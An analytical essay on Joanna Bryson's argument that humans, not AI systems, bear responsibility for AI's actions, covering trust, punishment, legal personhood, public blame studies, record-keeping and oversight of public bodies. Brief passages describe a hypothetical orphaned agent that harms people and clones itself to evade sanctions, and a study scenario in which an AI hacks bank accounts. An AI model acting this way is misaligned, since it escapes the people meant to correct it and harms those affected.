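# Joanna Bryson's claim that responsibility for AI always remains with humans

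## What Bryson claims, from the 2018 essay to 2026

Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist and Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a graduate school of governance in Berlin. According to her CV (2025), she spent a postdoctoral year at Harvard studying learning in primates and its uses for safe learning in software, then worked at the University of Bath from 2002 to 2020.

Bryson holds that an AI system is never accountable for what it does. In her view, the people and companies that build, own or operate the system must answer for its actions, however complex it is and however little supervision it has. The best-known statement of this position is in *No One Should Trust AI* (Bryson, 2018), a short essay that the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research invited and edited for a blog series on AI and global governance.

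### The essay of November 2018

Bryson defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She defines AI as a set of system development techniques that let machines compute actions or knowledge from data. The only peers of a development technique are other development techniques, which do not trust anything, so she concludes that no one can trust AI.

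She then argues that no human should need to trust AI, because engineers can build an AI system so that people know how likely it is to perform its assigned task and can find the humans behind it and hold them to account when it causes damage. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, calls her reasoning a "dual argument". The argument from peers depends on Bryson's definition of trust, but the argument from accountability would stand even if everyone rejected that definition, because it depends on what engineers and institutions can do.

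Bryson's 2018 version of the argument from peers is rather hasty. People who say they trust AI usually mean a particular car or chatbot rather than a set of techniques, so Bryson needs a separate reason why those are not peers either. The argument from accountability also has a gap, because knowing whom to blame when a machine misbehaves is different from knowing how it will behave. A passenger who knows which carmaker to sue still takes a risk by riding in the car. Testing before release, which Bryson also demands, narrows that gap, as does the extra care that makers presumably take when they expect to answer for failures.

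Bryson rejects the common claim that accountability is impossible for AI because the systems are complex, learn from data or act autonomously. She argues that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the humans inside them also learn and act autonomously, and their brains are harder to inspect than anything engineers build and maintain on purpose. In her view, accounts and logs of who did what, and why, are enough to settle credit and blame. She says that after every driverless car fatality up to then, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived, how it had interpreted its sensor readings and why it had acted as it did. The comparison with banks is a good answer to the worry about complexity, since nobody needs to understand a banker's neurons to audit a bank. It is weaker on autonomy, because the parts of a bank that learn and decide are people,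 whom a court can question.

The rest of the essay is about policy. Carmakers meet a high standard because regulators watch a dangerous industry closely, and Bryson wants the same basic standards for all software, with or without AI. She would hold either the manufacturer or whoever owns or operates the product liable for damage, unless they can prove due diligence with records of how they built, tested and monitored it. Local prosecutors would do most of the enforcement, alongside specialist regulators. Treaties would cover companies that operate across borders, and Bryson cites the European Union as a precedent. She also warns against making AI systems legal persons, because penalties do not deter them and corrupt people could hide behind them as they now hide behind shell companies.

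### The basic terms

Bryson defined these terms more precisely in 2026. The definitions below come from *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, her slides for AAMAS, a research conference on autonomous agents.

| Term | Bryson's meaning |
|---|---|
| Agent | Anything that brings about change, chemical agents included |
| Moral agent | An agent that a society considers responsible for its own actions |
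| Responsibility | A status that a society's moral agents assign to one another to uphold that society |
| Accountability | A society's capacity to trace responsibility |
| Transparency | The means of putting accountability into practice, with no value as an end in itself |
| Trust | A relationship between peers in which one does not micromanage the other and leaves the other free to defect |

An AI system is an agent in this sense, as is bleach. Whether it is a moral agent depends on what a society decides. The definitions are circular, since moral agents are those whom a society holds responsible, and responsibility is what moral agents assign to each other. They therefore allow a society to count machines as moral agents, and Bryson accepts this. In notes on a paper about the moral status of AI, Bryson (2018, *Posts in 2018*) describes both AI and ethics as human artefacts, so that AI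 has no necessary position in society and people have to decide on one. Her case against counting machines as moral agents therefore needs another premise, which she takes from the way punishment works.

In the 2026 slides, Bryson also gives the missing reason why particular machines are not peers. She sorts entities by whether they can know and carry out the law, and whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans meet both criteria. Animals are vulnerable but cannot know the law, and a shell company can use the law but has little to lose. An engineer could make an AI system unique and vulnerable, for instance by providing no way to save a copy. Bryson calls that bad design, and thinks people have a duty to build AI to which they owe nothing.

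Bryson has also changed her definition of trust. In 2018 she based it on uncertainty and belief in promises, but in 2026 she defines it in terms of control, as no longer supervising someone who could "defect" (a game theory term for breaking off cooperation for one's own gain). So while she ended the 2018 essay hoping that AI would make institutions more trustworthy, in the slides she advises against trusting powerful agencies at all and recommends systems that hold them to account.

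### A model of trust between strangers

The same 2018 notes connect the essay to a game theory paper that Bryson wrote with Paul Rauwolf. Bryson sums up the paper's lesson for technology policy as "The more you know, the less you need to trust."

Rauwolf and Bryson start from the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. An investor has one unit of money and can keep it or hand it to a trustee, in which case it triples. The trustee then returns a fraction *r* of the tripled money, so the investor ends with 3*r* and the trustee with 3(1 − *r*). The investor profits only if *r* is above 1/3. In a single round between strangers, the trustee gains nothing by returning anything, so a calculating investor should keep the money. People often invest anyway, and Rauwolf and Bryson wanted to know when this habit could be profitable.

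They simulated 500 investors and 500 trustees. Every trustee has its own return rate *r*, and every investor has a level of trust *t*, the probability that it will invest with a trustee it knows nothing about. In each round an investor meets *k* trustees and learns the return rate of each with probability *q*. It takes the best known offer above 1/3. If there is none, it picks an unknown trustee with probability *t* and otherwise keeps its money. After 500 rounds the players tend to copy those who earned more, with some random variation, and this repeats for 500 generations.

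Trust generally evolved when investors had some information but not all of it. When only one trustee was available, trust began to fail once *q* dropped below 0.3. At high values of *q*, trust stopped mattering because investors rarely faced an unknown trustee. Trusting and untrusting investors then did about equally well, so *t* drifted at random. Trustees became more generous as information and competition grew. When investors could compare several trustees and knew every return rate, the trustees had to give back almost everything.

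In a second experiment, the investors could also evolve a minimum acceptable offer. Given a choice of partners and partial information, they came to refuse offers that were profitable but unfair. In one sample run, with three trustees and a 50% chance of knowing each trustee's rate, the minimum stayed near one half. Refusal worked because the investor might take its money to a trustee whose rate it didn't know. When Rauwolf and Bryson set trust to zero, investors no longer gained by holding out for a fair share.

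The model fits the companies that sell AI much better than it fits their products, because its trustees have interests of their own and profit from cheating. Nothing in it corresponds to a machine without interests. It also has no courts, and no records that anyone consults after a loss. The information in *q* arrives before the investor chooses, while a log mostly helps people after something has gone wrong. The model implies that customers who know more about rival vendors, and can leave, should get better treatment. This result is useful for regulation and lends some support to the claim that informed people do not need to trust, but it has no bearing on whether anyone *can* trust a machine.

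### The ordinary sense of "trust"

The main objection to Bryson's definition of trust is that most people use the word more loosely. In *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, a paper from a 2018 workshop at Edinburgh Napier University, Andras, Esterle and colleagues distinguish three levels of trust. Inductive trust is an expectation based on past performance, as when a commuter stops thinking about a driverless car that has always behaved as expected. Social trust arises when the other party has its own goals and one has to judge whether they fit one's own. Moral trust depends on a shared sense of rights and obligations that can override self-interest. They observe that people who talk about trusting machines usually mean inductive trust. Bryson means something closer to the other two, so she and the people she contradicts are often talking about different things.

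*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) deliberately adopts the broad sense of trust, partly to match everyday language and partly because talk of trust sometimes seems to suit AI. Stephen Marsh goes further in the textbook chapter *The Elephant in the Room*. For Marsh, to trust is to accept that things may go wrong in a situation one does not control, and the trusted party need not know about it. He trusts a service dog in this way and asks how trusting a machine would differ. He also cites experiments from the 1990s by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, in which people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when they entered their ratings on that computer than on another one. The experiments are decent evidence that people treat machines as social actors, but Bryson's claim is about what people should do, which the experiments do not show.

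Many philosophers side with Bryson on the narrower point. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the literature and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. The usual test is whether people feel betrayed by a failure, as when a friend reveals a secret, or only disappointed, as when a car will not start. Durán and Pozzi call trust in objects like cars figurative. But requiring the parties to be *peers* goes further than requiring goodwill. Freiman reports that Braun, Bleher and Hummel raise prostheses, guide dogs and institutions as counterexamples to narrow accounts of trust. The guide dog is the most difficult of these for Bryson because it is not a peer by her tests, yet its owner's confidence in it looks like more than reliance on a tool. Scholars were still debating reliance and trust in AI at the end of 2025, which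 Ferrario (2025) found "somewhat disheartening".

If well-founded reliance counts as trust, Bryson's first conclusion is false as she words it, because people can trust AI and do so every day. It would hold only for *moral* trust, which nobody can have in a machine that makes no commitments. The argument from accountability would be almost unaffected. It would become advice to base reliance on tests and records, and to look for a human when something goes wrong. One reason to keep the strict usage anyway, from Freiman, is that calling a machine trustworthy invites people to assign responsibility to it and takes scrutiny off its makers. This is plausible, but Freiman argues it from concepts and offers no measurements. The strict usage also risks encouraging blanket scepticism, which Andras and colleagues warn keeps people from useful technology. They note that people tend to prefer human forecasters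 even after watching an algorithm do better. A reader who took the title *No One Should Trust AI* to mean "do not use it" would be adopting that blanket scepticism and misreading Bryson.

Marsh agrees with Bryson that transparency removes the need to trust, but they disagree about whether AI can be made transparent, which is an engineering question that a definition of trust can't settle. Marsh thinks that even the creator of a trained neural network can't make it transparent, so people have no option except to trust it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject the idea that AI is necessarily opaque and point to existing technical standards for transparency.

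### Restatements from 2018 to 2026

Bryson made the central point in a blog post of July 2018, some months before the essay appeared. A correspondent had asked how to make "synthetic persons" legally accountable if the law ever recognised them, and she replied that there is no way to do it. She said that the person who chooses to let an AI system run autonomously should pay the fine or go to jail, and that logs of the system's decisions should serve as evidence, much as a company's books do.

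Generative AI, which produces text or images, extended the claim to many more people. In *Generative AI use and human agency*, published in February 2025, Bryson listed twelve points, three of which concern accountability. In item 4 she repeats that legal penalties do not change an AI system's behaviour, though companies, or at least the people in them, may be held accountable. She adds that AI is like art rather than an artist, and deserves neither credit nor blame. In item 5 she says that users are accountable for whatever they produce with AI and must check it using expertise or an independent source. In item 7 she says that blaming AI for something one wrote is as wrong as blaming a pencil.

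The pencil is not a very good comparison, because generative AI can make up court cases. Bryson warns in the same list that it is often wrong while sounding confident. If a product misleads careful users, its maker seems to share the blame, which is consistent with item 4. But Bryson does not explain in the list how to divide responsibility between the company and the user.

Later in 2025, Schmitz and Bryson applied the idea to government, asking public bodies to keep "clear and just human lines of accountability" when they adopt AI. They argue that where responsibility disappears, someone has designed the technology or the institution badly. An updated version is due in a 2026 book. Bryson (2026) says in *Posts in 2026* that the update comments more directly on governments that turn from electoral democracies into electoral autocracies.

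Another 2026 chapter, *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (Bryson, 2026), deals with defence. Bryson developed it from an invited talk of May 2025 to help the United States, the European Union and other NATO members and partners cooperate. The Hertie School (2026), in a news item with the same title, reports that she compares American military and European approaches to regulating AI, discusses recent apparent failures of human control, and concludes that humans must write and safeguard the ethical rules for AI in international security. In 2018 she had called accountability "possible and desirable". The 2026 title replaces "desirable" with "necessary" and refers to control over a system while it runs, which is a stronger demand than tracing fault afterwards.

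Over these years Bryson has named several different people as the one who must answer: whoever lets the system run, its manufacturer, its owner or operator, and its user. She has never named the machine. Her position combines three claims, which need different kinds of support:

- **An AI system cannot be held responsible.** This depends on what machines are like and on how societies enforce their rules.
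- **People can identify the responsible humans if they build systems for that purpose.** This is a claim about engineering and record-keeping, and it can be true of one product and false of the next.
- **The law should make those humans answer.** This is a recommendation, and a legislature could accept the other two claims and still reject it.

The first claim does not imply the others. For example, a machine may be unfit to take the blame for an accident that no human could have foreseen or prevented.

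## Why an AI system cannot be the responsible party

Bryson's reason for ruling out the machine is that punishing it would achieve nothing. Bryson gave the argument only a few lines in the 2018 essay and later developed it with co-authors. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law works mainly by deterring people from wrongdoing.
2. Deterrence needs an agent with lasting aversions to losing things like liberty, status or property.
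3. People can edit, copy or delete any such aversion in software.
4. Therefore penalties on software deter no one, and a society that relies on penalties should not make software the responsible party.

Bryson and Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, defend the premise about deterrence by arguing that the law only seems to compensate people. When a killer goes to jail, the victim's partner gets back nothing like what he or she lost, but still perceives a victory. This describes criminal law well but civil law less well, because a payment can make up for a dented car, and an insured machine could pay without fearing anything. The argument is therefore weakest for small, insurable losses.

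The second premise comes from the way humans are built. Schmitz and Bryson call human aversions "permanent, intrinsic, and systemic". In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), Bryson gives the example of isolation, which people hate so much that long solitary confinement counts as torture. Dogs, sheep and guppies also do all they can to stay with their group. An engineer can make a robot say it dislikes being alone, but Bryson denies that anyone will build the aversion into it the way it is built into humans and other animals. Some AI systems can arguably understand legal texts, but Schmitz and Bryson find both that ability and the aversions only in adult humans who share enough culture to communicate about such things. They leave consciousness out of the argument because there is no agreed measure of it.

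Schmitz and Bryson accept that engineers can easily make an AI system respond to incentives, but they argue that engineers, an operator or a hacker can just as easily make it stop. This is the best part of the argument because it also shows that a court should instead punish, and so deter, whoever can switch off the system's response to fines.

A harder problem is that some humans cannot be deterred either. A fanatic who welcomes prison is still responsible for a murder. Bryson could answer that punishing the fanatic keeps the rule credible to everyone who fears prison. But then punishing a machine might also warn other people, even if the machine felt nothing. The most obvious way it could do so is by costing the owner money, in which case the penalty deters the owner.

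### Electronic persons and shell companies

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was only a recommendation, but it prompted Bryson to write a paper with two legal scholars that year.

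Bryson and her co-authors agreed that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person. Legal personality is a fiction that the law can extend to almost anything, and it already covers companies and some rivers. However, a legal duty has little effect if nobody can enforce it. They expected people to use electronic persons to avoid liability. They also worried that robots that nobody directs could violate people's rights and leave the victims with no one to sue.

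Bryson and her co-authors cite the International Tin Council as a precedent. A group of states used the Council to try to corner the world tin market. It ran up debts and became insolvent after the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors couldn't sue it in the English courts, and in 1989 the House of Lords refused to make the member states pay, because the creditors had dealt with the Council, not the states. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil", or look behind a legal person to the people who control it, but they rarely do. An electronic person could have a bank account, but a court would have nothing left to take once the account was empty.

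The Tin Council shows that a badly designed legal person can leave its creditors with nothing. A law could guard against this by requiring each electronic person to carry insurance, or by keeping its makers liable as well. But if the makers are still liable and also pay for the insurance, it is unclear what the electronic person is for. Chesterman (2026) similarly argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should at present. He would rather require traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and financial security against possible harm.

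### Companies feel nothing either

An obvious objection to the argument from punishment is that the law treats a company as a person and fines it, even though a company feels no pain and can't go to jail. Bryson and Theodorou reply that treating companies this way is a convenience, which works only to the extent that human justice deters the real people involved. Deterrence fails in a shell company, because the people who would suffer from a penalty are not the people who make the decisions.

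This is a good reply, but it changes the test to whether a penalty reaches a human who can change what the legal person does, so the legal person's own feelings no longer matter. An AI system could pass that test if investors controlled it and lost money whenever it caused harm. The reply therefore allows AI systems to be legal persons in the same thin sense as companies. But it rules out using them to replace the humans behind them, which the Parliament's wording seemed to invite.

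Chesterman thinks the analogy with companies fails for another reason. A company is a group of humans, and investigators can ultimately trace its decisions to some of them, whereas an AI system may be opaque even to its creators. If lawmakers do want a legal vehicle for an AI system, he suggests using a corporate structure, with the usual rules and a transparent limit on liability.

### Two rival accounts of moral agency

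Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be accountable for a moral action without being responsible for it. They called this "mind-less morality" and proposed that people deal with misbehaving machines by monitoring and modifying them, moving them to a disconnected part of cyberspace, or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these measures are ordinary cybersecurity. A program need not have any concept of deletion or sense of kinship with programs that have disappeared, so deleting one teaches the others nothing. They compare deletion to swatting a fly, which nobody describes as holding the fly responsible.

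Much of this dispute is about words. In both accounts humans control the machine and are responsible for it, and Schmitz and Bryson admit that the two models are structurally compatible. They object that calling a deleted program "accountable" could make people think someone has been held responsible for the harm.

Mark Coeckelbergh poses more of a challenge, because he holds that moral status depends on how a society perceives and relates to a thing, not on its objective properties. Schmitz and Bryson concede that this may be the best description of how people now assign moral status to AI, since human-like design strongly affects them. But they think it is a bad guide to policy, because a company could then buy moral status for its products with clever design and a large advertising budget.

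Bryson is closer to Coeckelbergh than this reply suggests. By her own definition, a moral agent is whatever a society considers responsible, so she can't say that a society that blames its chatbots is factually wrong. She can only say that it has made a bad choice, because this weakens its control over the people who make chatbots. Coeckelbergh's account is also mainly about which things deserve protection. A society could decide to protect a companion robot from cruelty and still make its manufacturer pay for any damage.

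Schmitz and Bryson warn that both views, if misapplied, can produce what they call an *ethics sink*, a responsibility gap that people hide by treating something unsuitable as a moral agent. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems fairly answerable. Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops a claimant's payments, blames "the algorithm" and deletes it. The office seems to have dealt with the culprit, so nobody asks who bought the software or who skipped the checks.

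### Agents without an owner

So far there has always been a human to hold liable. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider what happens when there isn't. Like Bryson, they think societies decide who or what is a person. They treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that lawmakers can grant or impose separately. An AI system could, for example, be subject to penalties without having the right to vote.

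Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it causes harm. They argue that requiring every agent to have a registered owner would not be enough, because owners die or hide behind anonymous companies. Even if the victim finds the owner, the owner may plead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. They would therefore let courts act against the agent itself by seizing its money or withdrawing its registration. The model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach.

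However, a court can take an agent's money without declaring the agent a person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that a suit against a ship gives the ship no legal standing. It gives the court power over absent or unknown people with an interest in the property, as in an 1828 American case against 422 casks of wine. This weakens the analogy with ships considerably. A ship also usually has an owner who wants it back and is therefore put under pressure by its arrest, whereas seizure from an orphaned agent may do no more than compensate the victim.

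Bryson's argument is weakest on whether penalties could influence an AI agent when the people who would normally edit its motives are gone. If its makers built it to protect its capital, the threat of losing that capital might well change what it does. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein, who use game theory to argue that penalties can deter AI systems that own property, as they deter companies, because those systems have something to lose.

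Copying is a bigger problem here than editing. Leibo and colleagues concede that an agent under sanctions could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes an indebted company and opens another. Their remedies include permanent identifiers, deposits that the agent forfeits, and records of which agent created which. They also want the few companies that train the underlying models to refuse service to agents under sanctions. This makes the scheme rely on identifiable companies again, and it would not stop an agent that runs on a model anyone can download.

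Bryson's argument shows that AI personhood should not replace human liability, but it doesn't fully answer the case of the orphaned agent. She could say that the law should punish anyone who releases such an agent. That might discourage future releases, but it would not compensate the victims of an agent that is still running after its owner has died. A power to seize the agent's assets would help those victims, whether or not the agent is legally a person.

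### From "today" to "never"

Bryson's wording has become stronger. In the 2017 paper, she and her co-authors allowed that very careful planning might reveal ways to hold robots to account, though they concluded that machines should never become legal persons. In 2018 she wrote that "today" there is no way to build AI that legal deterrence would sway as it sways humans or other social animals. A year later, Bryson and Theodorou thought that "probably" nobody can build such a machine, and were certain that nobody can build one and guarantee its safety. In 2025, Schmitz and Bryson wrote that digital systems "can never be rationally treated as either legal or moral agents."

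Schmitz and Bryson give several reasons, besides the ease of editing AI systems, why such a system can never be the responsible party. Law works between humans partly because they have roughly similar power and similar biological motives, while digital systems can change and grow almost instantly. AI systems are also so entangled with large companies that no one could persuade or deter them as separate parties. A very large model might be too expensive to replace at will, which would give it some permanence. But there would be only a few such models, and Schmitz and Bryson think a government staffed by copies of them would lose the variety of moral outlooks that makes a civil service stable.

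These are good reasons not to treat current commercial AI as a moral agent. They don't show that AI could "never" be one, because most of them describe how companies build and sell software now. Schmitz and Bryson imagine a system whose motives nobody could alter and reject it as unsuitable for a government bureaucracy, which is a narrower conclusion. Bryson also accepts in her 2026 slides that an engineer could make an AI system unique and vulnerable, though she calls that bad design. The "never" therefore makes more sense as advice against building or recognising such agents than as a claim that they are impossible.

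Other scholars leave the question open. Chesterman thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every domain, might force lawyers to reconsider. Alexander and colleagues go further, arguing that the law may eventually have to treat some advanced AI systems as persons in their own right to remain consistent. They ask, for instance, what courts will do when people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

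### The public wish to punish AI

Many people want to punish AI even though they doubt that it would work. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about an offence in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human, whom the text described as either supervised or completely autonomous. Participants then rated the offender on four-point scales that started at zero. The averages were:

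| Rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Before reading the story, participants in the AI and robot groups also said what they thought punishing such a machine would achieve. On a five-point scale with zero in the middle, they tended to disagree that it would deter future offences (−0.75) or satisfy the need for retribution (−0.89). They were more hopeful that the machine would learn from its mistake (+0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages. Lima and colleagues found similar results in a demographically representative sample of 244 people.

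The participants largely accepted Bryson's view that penalties don't deter machines, but many wanted to punish the machines anyway, though a significant number assigned them no punishment. They also held manufacturers, supervisors and others responsible. The stories they judged were short and left out most of what a court would hear. It is also unclear what people mean by punishing a machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) lists it as an open question whether the public would count deletion as a punishment.

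More recent experiments suggest that blame depends on who chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI system's blame at 78.4 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second study, some participants read that the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, and they rated the AI system at 47.4 and the user at 86.7. People seem to blame the machine most when it acts with little instruction. As companies sell more autonomous agents, they may find it easier to blame the machine.

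Surveys like these offer some evidence of what societies are likely to decide, which matters given Bryson's definition of a moral agent, but they can't settle who should be responsible. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree with her that AI can't be responsible, but they think institutions should study the blame people place on it for clues about what went wrong. For example, people who say they don't understand a system may be reacting to a lack of transparency, and people who say it overruled them may be reacting to a lack of human control.

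The most awkward result for Bryson comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the AI system itself, and 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some of it. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

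Some of the machine's share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI system, depending on the calculation. Some increase is only arithmetic, because the remaining parties' shares had to add up to 100%. But the increase can still cost victims a lot of money, since under some American rules a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. Bryson wants the companies behind AI to pay for the harm it does, and telling jurors that the machine can't be at fault is not enough to achieve that.

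## Keeping records that let responsibility be traced

Before a court can make a company pay for harm done by an AI system, someone has to find out what went wrong and which people were responsible. The company holds nearly all the evidence, and it can't recreate what it never wrote down. Bryson therefore wants organisations to keep records from the first line of code.

### What to record

The list in Bryson's 2018 essay follows a product through its life. It starts with what code the developers wrote, who wrote it, when, and why. After a failure, investigators can use this record to find which change introduced the fault and whom to ask about it. Software teams normally use a revision control system, which stores each version of a program with the author and time of every change. But Bryson and Theodorou point out that some teams don't give each developer a separate login, or don't write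 down the reasons for a change. A court may need the reasons most, because a missing safety check could be an accident or a deliberate way to save money.

The records also cover software libraries (ready-made code that developers build in), data and hardware. They show whether a fault came from the company's own work or from outside, such as a supplier's code or training data that left out part of the population. Bryson and Theodorou call the disregard for the origins of libraries and data scandalous. They see no technical reason for it, but there is now a commercial one. Schmitz and Bryson note that a few large providers supply increasingly general-purpose models, and that providers commonly hide a model's workings from its users. Only the provider can record what went into a model, though customers can record which model they used and when.

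Bryson also wants companies to document their tests before release, and to monitor and maintain the software while people use it. The test records show whether the company knew about a fault, or would have found it with a reasonable amount of testing. The monitoring records show when the fault first appeared in use and how long the company took to react.

The log of what the system perceived and did belongs to this last stage. Investigators use it to learn what happened, and newspapers could explain fatal driverless-car crashes within a week because the cars had kept such logs. Bryson and Theodorou say keeping such a log isn't difficult, but somebody has to decide to do it. In the car industry, regulators enforce that decision.

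Good records also protect a careful company. In the abstract of a conference talk, Bryson (2019) wrote that people can use extremely complex AI if there is enough documentation, live testing and "ring fencing" to demonstrate due diligence. A careless company has an incentive to keep poor records, since good ones could be the best evidence against it. Bryson's rule that a company is liable unless it can prove due diligence addresses this rather well, because a gap in the records counts against the company.

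### Limiting what a system can alter

Ring-fencing means deciding in advance which parts of a system its own learning can change. Bryson and Theodorou recommend building AI from modules, each with a limited job and only the information it needs. Their example is a car's navigation system. The car may add to shared traffic data, but it doesn't need to rewrite the algorithm that picks routes. The traffic data can't alter the map of the roads, and neither directly controls whether the car moves.

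They describe their own method, Behaviour Oriented Design. The designers list the actions the system should perform and what it must perceive or remember for each. They build modules around these skills and allow learning only where the system has to adapt. Then they write a separate plan that ranks the system's goals. A planner checks the ranking hundreds or thousands of times a second, so that an urgent goal such as safety can interrupt whatever the system is doing. The planner doesn't normally change the ranking.

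This helps trace responsibility because people chose the priorities and wrote them down. Suppose a cleaning robot runs into a child. Engineers can check whether the plan ranked cleaning above avoiding obstacles or whether the module that detects obstacles failed, and then trace the fault to the people who worked on that part. Theodorou also developed a display that lights up parts of the plan as the robot uses them. In their group's studies, people who watched a robot without the display credited it with abilities it didn't have. People who saw the display had more realistic expectations, although they also rated the robot as more intelligent.

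Bryson and Theodorou argue that limits make learning faster, because the system has fewer possibilities to search, and also safer. They say an AI system built to learn chess will never shoot someone who comes to turn it off, because it has no access to guns and no representation of a power switch.

But unlike a chess program, a large language model learns from text about nearly everything, so its makers can't keep it safe by leaving out the concept of a switch. They can still treat the whole model as one module and restrict which files, accounts and tools it can reach, but that works only if someone can say beforehand what the system must not do. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that designers can't build adequate controls when the context changes or nobody has constrained the system's scope. Both conditions are common with general-purpose agents.

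### The objection that AI is too opaque

Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can assign responsibility without a full mechanical understanding of an AI system. Critics object that nobody can audit a system that learned its own rules. An engineer can print every number inside a neural network and still be unable to say why it refused a loan. Schmitz and Bryson accept that a full mechanical understanding has long been out of reach, and that the growth of the models has made this worse.

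One reply is the comparison with banks and governments, to which Bryson and Theodorou add some detail. Employees may be dishonest, careless, upset or incompetent, but companies can still show due diligence. They can do this with financial accounts, access permissions and minutes of the meetings where executives made decisions, all of which outside regulators can check. Bryson and Theodorou write that transparency should provide enough information to keep humans accountable, and that its goal "is never complete comprehension".

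Bryson made a similar point about audits in a keynote at GOTO Copenhagen, a software conference. InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (May 2026) reports her saying that nobody is going to audit what each neuron in a network is doing. Audits under the European Union's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, examine the process. Auditors ask whether the company followed best practice, which tests it ran and how it knew the product was ready for release. Bryson added that a company shouldn't deliver a product if it can't tell whether the outputs are acceptable, and that the law should favour the simplest AI that does the job.

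Process audits are a good way to catch negligence, but they are weaker evidence that a system is safe, because a company can follow every recommended step and still release a fault that its tests miss. They also depend on an agreed standard of best practice. Bryson (2024), in *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, expects the industry to supply most of that standard, as companies establish and publish good methods and their competitors have to keep up. If common practice in an industry is poor, the standard may be low for some time.

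Schmitz and Bryson also rely on *functional evaluation*, checking that a system does its job by looking at its inputs and outputs, without understanding its inner workings. Their example is a system that highlights disputed points in two documents. An official can't see how the model found the points, but can read the documents and check them. They think such evaluation is "always feasible" in a bureaucracy, on the loose assumption that bureaucracies work from laws humans can read and produce results humans can interpret.

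Functional evaluation, which judges a system by its inputs and outputs, is probably enough for many office tasks but not all, and an agency has to pay for the hours it takes. If a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check fairly quickly that each one is a real dispute. But to find the points the system missed, the official has to read both documents in full, which is the work the system was supposed to save. Predictions are even harder to check. If an office rejects a claimant because a system predicts fraud, it may never learn whether the prediction was right. Manheim and Homewood also think that supervisors generally need to understand more than inputs and outputs, including how the parts of a system interact and how it responds to different kinds of change.

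### A framework for public bodies

Schmitz and Bryson propose three rules for government agencies that adopt AI:

1. Maintain clear and just human lines of accountability for any decision that involves AI.
2. Ensure that humans can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. Introduce AI only where it does not inhibit the agency's legitimacy or stewardship.

The first rule is meant to prevent ethics sinks. Humans must ultimately be responsible for everything the agency does, including what outside vendors and consultants contribute. Those humans need both an aversion to punishment and discretion, meaning some freedom to decide otherwise. Someone who can be punished but has no discretion is a "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish.

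The second rule follows from Schmitz and Bryson's view that it is illegitimate to credit or blame people for outputs that humans can't verify, at least within a range of certainty that the agency sets in advance. Being able to check an output doesn't by itself make someone responsible for it.

In the third rule, legitimacy means faithfully carrying out the laws an elected legislature has passed. Stewardship is the long-term stability that civil servants provide, partly by interpreting vague rules and questioning bad instructions. The two can conflict, since software that applies a new policy overnight may bypass the officials who would have noticed that the policy was unworkable. Schmitz and Bryson think this conflict will rarely matter, because most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve on one aim without damaging the other. They base this on general research into public administration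 and offer no measurements from agencies that use AI.

### An invented example: 600 decisions a day

A benefits agency might use an AI system that drafts 600 decisions a day. If one officer signs them all in a seven-hour day, each decision gets 42 seconds. If a real check, in which the officer opens the file and compares the draft with the rules, takes six minutes, one officer can check 70 decisions a day, and the agency would need about nine officers to check all 600.

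Suppose also that 3% of the drafts are wrong, or 18 a day. If the officer properly checks a random sample of 70, they will find about two of the errors on average (70 × 0.03 = 2.1), and the other 16 will go out to claimants. On roughly one day in ten, the sample will contain no errors.

Signing all 600 fails the second rule, because the officer can't verify in 42 seconds what takes six minutes to check. It also fails the first. The officer's name is on every decision, so the line of accountability is clear, but it isn't just, because the officer would take the blame without having had time to exercise discretion. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the agency breaks the third rule, but it probably does if it dismissed the other officers when it bought the system, since Schmitz and Bryson want enough staff to absorb crises and preserve institutional knowledge.

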